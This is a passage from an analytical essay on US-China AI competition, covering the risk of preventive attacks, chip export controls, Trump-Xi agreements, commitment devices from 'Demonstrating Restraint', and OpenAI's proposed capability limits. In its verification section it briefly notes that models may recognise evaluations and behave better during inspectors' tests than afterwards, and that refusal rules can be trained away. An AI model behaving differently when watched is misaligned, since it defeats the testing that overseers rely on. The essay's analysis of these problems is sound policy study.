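Americans can also interpret the same Chinese statements differently. In July 2026, Xi gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global order for AI. CSIS interpreted this as declaring an intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. Leading a global order could mean that, but it could also mean supplying cheap models to other countries and having more say over international rules, which would fit the gradual view. An American government that assumed the harsher interpretation was correct could fear a Chinese monopoly more than China's conduct so far justifies.

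A country can also move from one of these three views to another. A fast follower can stay calm only while it believes it can still catch up. If the United States stopped China from buying chips, learning from American research and copying American models, China might start to fear that it would never catch up, even if it had previously been content to come second.

### Export controls as a way to keep a lead

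Restricting chip exports serves some of the same purposes as a preserving attack, without violence. It slows the follower by making advanced models harder to train and run. The United States does not have to find secret data centres or risk immediate military retaliation, and it can tighten or relax the controls as circumstances change.

Earlier restrictions did not stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The latest restriction, an American rule, closes that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

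Moonshot reportedly expects its major releases to come a year apart instead of six months if it loses this access entirely. Suppose each new Chinese model is four months behind the best American one on the day of its release. With a new model every six months, the gap grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. With one new model a year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. The average gap therefore widens by three months, and it could widen further if having less computing power for development left Moonshot's new models more than four months behind at release. But other companies may depend less on foreign data centres.

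Controls of this kind are more likely to lengthen a lead than to create a monopoly. They make the leader less tempted to attack, because they give it a safer way to slow its rival, but they may make the follower more tempted. In 1941, the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to restrain it, and Japanese leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out. Similarly, players in *Intelligence Rising* who ran short of computing power sometimes invaded Taiwan to try to seize more. But China depends much less on American chips than Japan did on American oil, and it can make some chips of its own.

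So far, China does not seem to be treating the controls as a reason to fight. The new rule took effect on the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders still agreed to extend a trade truce that was due to expire in January, and discussed tariff cuts worth roughly $60 billion. Xi may have judged that he could accept slower access to chips, or that China would soon need them less.

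### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Xi and Trump had already discussed AI at the White House in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. They nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In an incident like the one in "Robot Insurgency", China could use such a channel to deny responsibility quickly, but the Americans would still have to decide whether to believe it.

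The United States and China agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump rejected global regulation the same day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but they did not go into what it meant. He may have meant AI in general, because the White House had announced in September that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. His remark therefore does not show that they discussed a system that could give one of them lasting superiority.

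US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result of the talks. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person switched the system on.

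An understanding about human involvement could still be useful. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage states, especially weaker ones that are losing ground, to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. If both governments kept people in charge, they would be less likely to start a war because of a software error. But the understanding, as Bessent described it, would not forbid a preventive attack. A president could order the bombing of a data centre without violating it. The leaders also announced no limit on either country's progress in AI and no promise to leave the other's AI programme alone.

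### Why nobody has attacked

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have attacked a rival to stop its AI development. The closest case is Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres, but Iran does not seem to have had that aim. A secret attack may have happened without the victim noticing or disclosing it, so the evidence that there has been no such bombing is much stronger than the evidence that there has been no sabotage.

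One explanation for the calm is that attacking China or the United States would risk nuclear war and might delay the victim's programme only briefly. American conduct towards Iran supports this. The United States has attacked Iran twice since June 2025, partly over its nuclear programme, so its leaders have no general objection to preventive attack. China's ability to retaliate is an obvious reason for treating China differently from Iran.

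The other explanation is that leaders do not yet believe a decisive shift in power is near. Mazarr thinks neither side is behaving as if it expects one, and Rendall and colleagues similarly doubt that policymakers take superintelligence seriously. The Shenzhen summit fits this explanation better than the first. If Xi had thought the United States was months away from permanent superiority, he could still have decided that an attack was too dangerous, but he would probably have made halting the American programme his main demand. Instead, he extended a trade truce and agreed to buy more American farm products.

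Both explanations can be true, and both predict calm for now, but they differ on what would happen if leaders became more confident that the shift in power was real. In the earlier example, stopping the shift was worth 3.6 to the attacker. Suppose a strike has a 30 per cent chance of success, and leaders see only a 10 per cent chance that the shift is real. The strike is then worth about 0.11, so they would not attack if the expected harm to them from striking was 0.5. If a breakthrough raised their estimate to 90 per cent, the strike would be worth about 0.97, and they would attack. If the expected harm was 2.5, because a strike might lead to nuclear war, they would hold back in both cases.

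For open attacks on China or the United States, the higher estimate of the attacker's losses seems closer to the truth, so governments might still refrain from attacking even if their beliefs changed. Secret sabotage exposes the attacker to much smaller losses. If disbelief is the main reason governments refrain from it, it could begin soon after one government became convinced that the other was about to pull far ahead.

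## Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

If fear of a rival's monopoly might lead governments to attack, the state about to gain that monopoly could try to reassure them. But a state that is growing stronger has trouble committing to its promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might overcome this problem. They say a state "tramples" a rival if it uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten that country's survival. A restrained state would not do this even if it easily could.

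Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might attack because it believed otherwise. They argue that restraint would be in America's interest, because avoiding a war with a near-equal is worth more than keeping the ability to overpower it.

The American government would have to make the promise, although private companies build the systems. Rivals may not distinguish between the companies and the government. After Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

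### Making a promise costly

If a promise of restraint cost nothing, an aggressive state would make it as readily as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest therefore consider four kinds of cost that might make such a promise believable.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
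| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow its rules |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | AI chips held abroad as a deposit |

A rival can learn almost nothing about a leader's intentions from the sunk or instalment costs the leader accepts. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leader 3 units worse off. A peaceful leader would accept costs of up to 3 to prevent it. An aggressive leader that expected to gain 10 from domination would accept even higher costs, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any cost that a peaceful leader would.

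Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what the leader would want to do later. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty for breaking the promise must at least equal the gain from domination. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 11, even an aggressive leader keeps its word, so the rival does not need to know what kind of leader it faces. If the penalty is only 8, an aggressive leader breaks the promise and comes out ahead by 2.

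In one special case, the promise also reveals whether the leader is aggressive. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of its rivals catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. It would then refuse a large enough penalty, and its rivals would learn that it is aggressive. Such a leader is also the most likely to launch a preserving attack.

### A much stronger state, and a change of mind

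A penalty that looks large today might hardly matter to a state with transformative AI. A deposit worth 5 per cent of American national income would be worth only half a per cent if the economy grew tenfold. Damage to America's reputation might not be enough of a deterrent either. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since American leaders might rather be admired than rule as tyrants, but probably not enough by itself to make them keep a promise.

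Intentions can also change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. In the model, the rival holds back only if the chance that a peaceful leader turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being dominated. If being dominated would harm the rival ten times as much as a preventive war, it can tolerate a chance of up to 10 per cent.

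The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that such a change of mind could undo even a promise backed by a large penalty. This seems too pessimistic, because a penalty greater than the gain from domination would restrain even an aggressive leader. A change of mind is dangerous if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders value domination more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

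A rival is much easier to reassure if it already doubts the danger. It may not believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Americans would use it to trample others. With the same losses of 1 from attacking and 10 from being trampled, a rival that was sure the United States could and would get the advantage would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that Americans would then trample it. If it gave each of the first two beliefs an even chance, it would attack only if that chance exceeded 40 per cent. The promise may not need to last forever either, because the rival may expect to catch up.

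But a breakthrough could quickly remove these doubts. If it raised the first two chances to 90 per cent each, the rival would attack once it put its chance of being trampled above about 12 per cent. A promise that had been enough for years could suddenly be too weak, so the leader would need stronger measures in place before its rivals demanded them.

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. This may be the easiest way to reassure rivals. But he admits that the American government has little influence over how AGI is described compared with companies, which have strong reasons to impress investors.

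### What a rival could check

One of Patell and Guest's more practical suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. The United States has already endorsed the principle in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The rule would be a modest signal even if Americans could get around it. More ambitiously, if every American system refused to help with trampling, the rule could become what they call a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes trampling impossible.

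If China wanted to check, it could read the published rule, ask the public version of the model to help attack another country's power grid, and see it refuse. China would learn very little from this about the version the American armed forces used. Chinese inspectors would need access to that version and a way to confirm it was the one in use. Even then, anyone with the model's files could cheaply train it to stop refusing after the inspectors had left.

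Testing may also become less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model that recognised the Chinese inspectors' test might behave better during it than afterwards.

China would also have to make sure that the United States had no secret second model, perhaps by tracking most of the large computers in the United States. And a model that obeyed the rule could still help invent useful things, such as better sensors, which the navy could use to hunt submarines. Forbidding all such research would lose much of the benefit of having the AI.

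Another difficulty is that AI systems help build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that a model could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same rule. But a bad rule would then be very hard to correct, and many researchers consider the ability to correct an AI's goals essential for safety.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, explain why governments might not allow such inspections. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces, but inspecting an advanced AI model could reveal algorithms, training data and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form "AI cartels" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware. That could help China identify the military's model, but it wouldn't help China rule out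 a hidden one.

Better verification tools might make more agreements possible. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy that recommends building technology to verify potential agreements, as part of keeping America's options open.

China could more easily check changes to American law. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, including covert ones. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, in which case this definition would not cover it. A president could also ignore the law, as some members of Congress think President Trump did when he bombed Iran in 2025 without Congress's approval.

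Depositing chips abroad would avoid many of the problems of inspecting models. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The deposit would have to be large compared with America's remaining computing power, and the United States might use its new military strength to take the chips back. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a drastic arrangement today.

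A promise not to trample rivals would also still allow some attacks. The United States could sabotage a Chinese data centre to preserve its monopoly without threatening China's survival, and this would not count as trampling under Patell and Guest's definition. A rule protecting sovereignty would probably forbid it.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller groups the ways to avert preventive attacks into three types, which states can combine. They can protect their AI programmes so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward rivals so that peace looks better to them than attacking.

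Protection costs money up front and can slow research. It may also be of little use if the defender leaves one weak point, since the attacker can choose where to strike. Some of the spending might still be worthwhile. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy.

A state's defences affect the other side's decision more than its own. If the United States hardened its data centres, China would have less reason to launch a denying attack, but the United States could still attack China to preserve a monopoly. It might be more willing to do so, because it would have less to fear from retaliation against its data centres. China's defences would do more to prevent an American attack. In the earlier example, a strike with a 60 per cent chance of success was worth 1.94 to the leader. If the follower's defences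 halved that chance, the strike would be worth 0.97.

Mueller's first approach also includes destroying a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them. This might protect the leader's AI programme, but it would itself be a preventive attack.

Threats seem to take less effort because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces, but they work best against large, open attacks. A government considering a small act of sabotage may doubt that its rival would start a war over it, and may expect to escape blame. Setting an explicit limit can make the threat more believable, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Mueller therefore recommends getting better at tracing attacks, which deters sabotage without giving the other side much to fear.

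To reassure its rivals, a state must give up some secrecy, protection or freedom of action. Mueller's examples include joint AI development by American and Chinese firms, greater openness, and deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure vulnerable. He suggests that even a multinational project that excluded China might calm Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. But reputations change slowly, and a rival can always find words or actions that confirm its suspicions. Rewards work best if they continue only while both sides behave well.

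The approaches can conflict. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but also better able to attack.

Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy mostly emphasizes protection, drawing on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Making the American AI industry more resilient would mainly discourage denying attacks. The planned defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces could also make a preserving attack less tempting, because the leader would have less to fear from a rival's AGI. But those defences would be expensive, and China might see some as preparations for attack.

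In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". Its main element is resilience throughout society, including protected infrastructure, better cybersecurity and plans for operating during disruptions. It also calls for better intelligence on AI programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, which would rule out both preserving and denying attacks.

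Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He wants each to keep an assured ability to retaliate, as in the Cold War, so that neither could expect to get away with an attack. His strategy depends heavily on AI progress being gradual and uneven. If one state suddenly pulled far ahead, its promise would face both obstacles that Patell and Guest identify, and its rival might have no time to restore its defences. The strategy would also be demanding, since both states would have to prepare their societies for disruption while continuing to compete in AI.

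| Approach | Main cost | Effect on denying attacks | Effect on preserving attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader protects its own sites | Spending in advance, slower research | Less likely to succeed | Little, or makes them safer for the leader |
| Leader threatens retaliation | Danger of having to carry it out | Deters open attacks better than secret ones | Little |
| Leader reassures rivals | Less secrecy or freedom of action | Reduces the motive, if rivals believe it | Helps only if the leader also promises not to attack |
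| Rideout | Resilience and new military defences | Less likely to succeed | Reduces the leader's fear of losing its monopoly |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Society-wide preparation and continued AI investment | Reduces the motive and the chance of success | A promise forbids them, backed by retaliation |

### Avoiding a monopoly altogether

States could instead try to prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly. They could keep their AI capabilities roughly balanced. Hendrycks and colleagues would do this partly through MAIM's threats of sabotage. A leader could also let others catch up by sharing its technology, or install chips with built-in limits on what its AI could do. Patell and Guest note that the necessary hardware might take several years to develop.

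A real balance would remove much of the reason for both kinds of attack, but the leader would have to give up its advantage voluntarily. In the earlier example, letting the follower catch up left the leader 3.6 worse off. If keeping the monopoly risked a war that would leave the leader 50 worse off, sharing would be better if the chance of war were above about 7 per cent. Someone who thinks war very unlikely would see little reason to share. Sharing could also give dangerous abilities to more people who might misuse them.

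A moratorium would stop everyone before the dangerous systems existed. To work, it would have to change the incentives for sabotage in Root's single-round game, or catch cheating early. The leader would worry that its rival would use the pause to catch up. The rival might refuse to open its laboratories before the leader had given anything up, as the Soviet Union did in response to the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons.

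In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. Countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' compute. Public research would weaken the leader's monopoly and make its rivals less afraid of falling behind. But the leader would have to accept these terms while it was still ahead, and a small group could use the published research in a secret project.

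### The limits proposed by OpenAI

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits themselves. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Pachocki's proposal for a shared measure based on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing they have adequate safeguards.

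Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model seems to be choosing between when it predicts the next fragment of text. METR analysed the recent fall in its logarithm, which is called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2.0). He wants companies to agree not to pass a first limit until they have better ways of monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

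Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, pointing out that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more fragments than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 7.6. If one company divides the line into 10 fragments and the other into 12, their losses per fragment are 0.76 and 0.63, so the second model would look much closer to the limit even though it was no better.

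A common test scored per character could fix this, but companies might train their models on it. The test also wouldn't resolve Kaplan's other objection, that loss doesn't reflect what models learn after their initial training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan expects a limit on loss alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful outputs. He warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

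Pachocki allowed for measurements other than perplexity, which partly meets this objection. Enforcement is a harder problem. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check compliance, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause makes their support for limits more believable, but in Patell and Guest's terms it is a sunk cost, which a company or government hoping to dominate later might also accept.

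The proposed limits are also designed to keep AI under human control rather than keep countries equal. They could reassure a government that feared an American company would lose control of its system. They would do less to reassure a government that feared the United States would use a well-controlled system against it, because American companies could exceed the limits as soon as their safeguards were good enough.

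If only American companies accepted the limits, Chinese companies would have time to catch up. China would then have less reason to attack in order to prevent an American monopoly, but the American government might tighten its restrictions on China, or consider force, to keep its lead.
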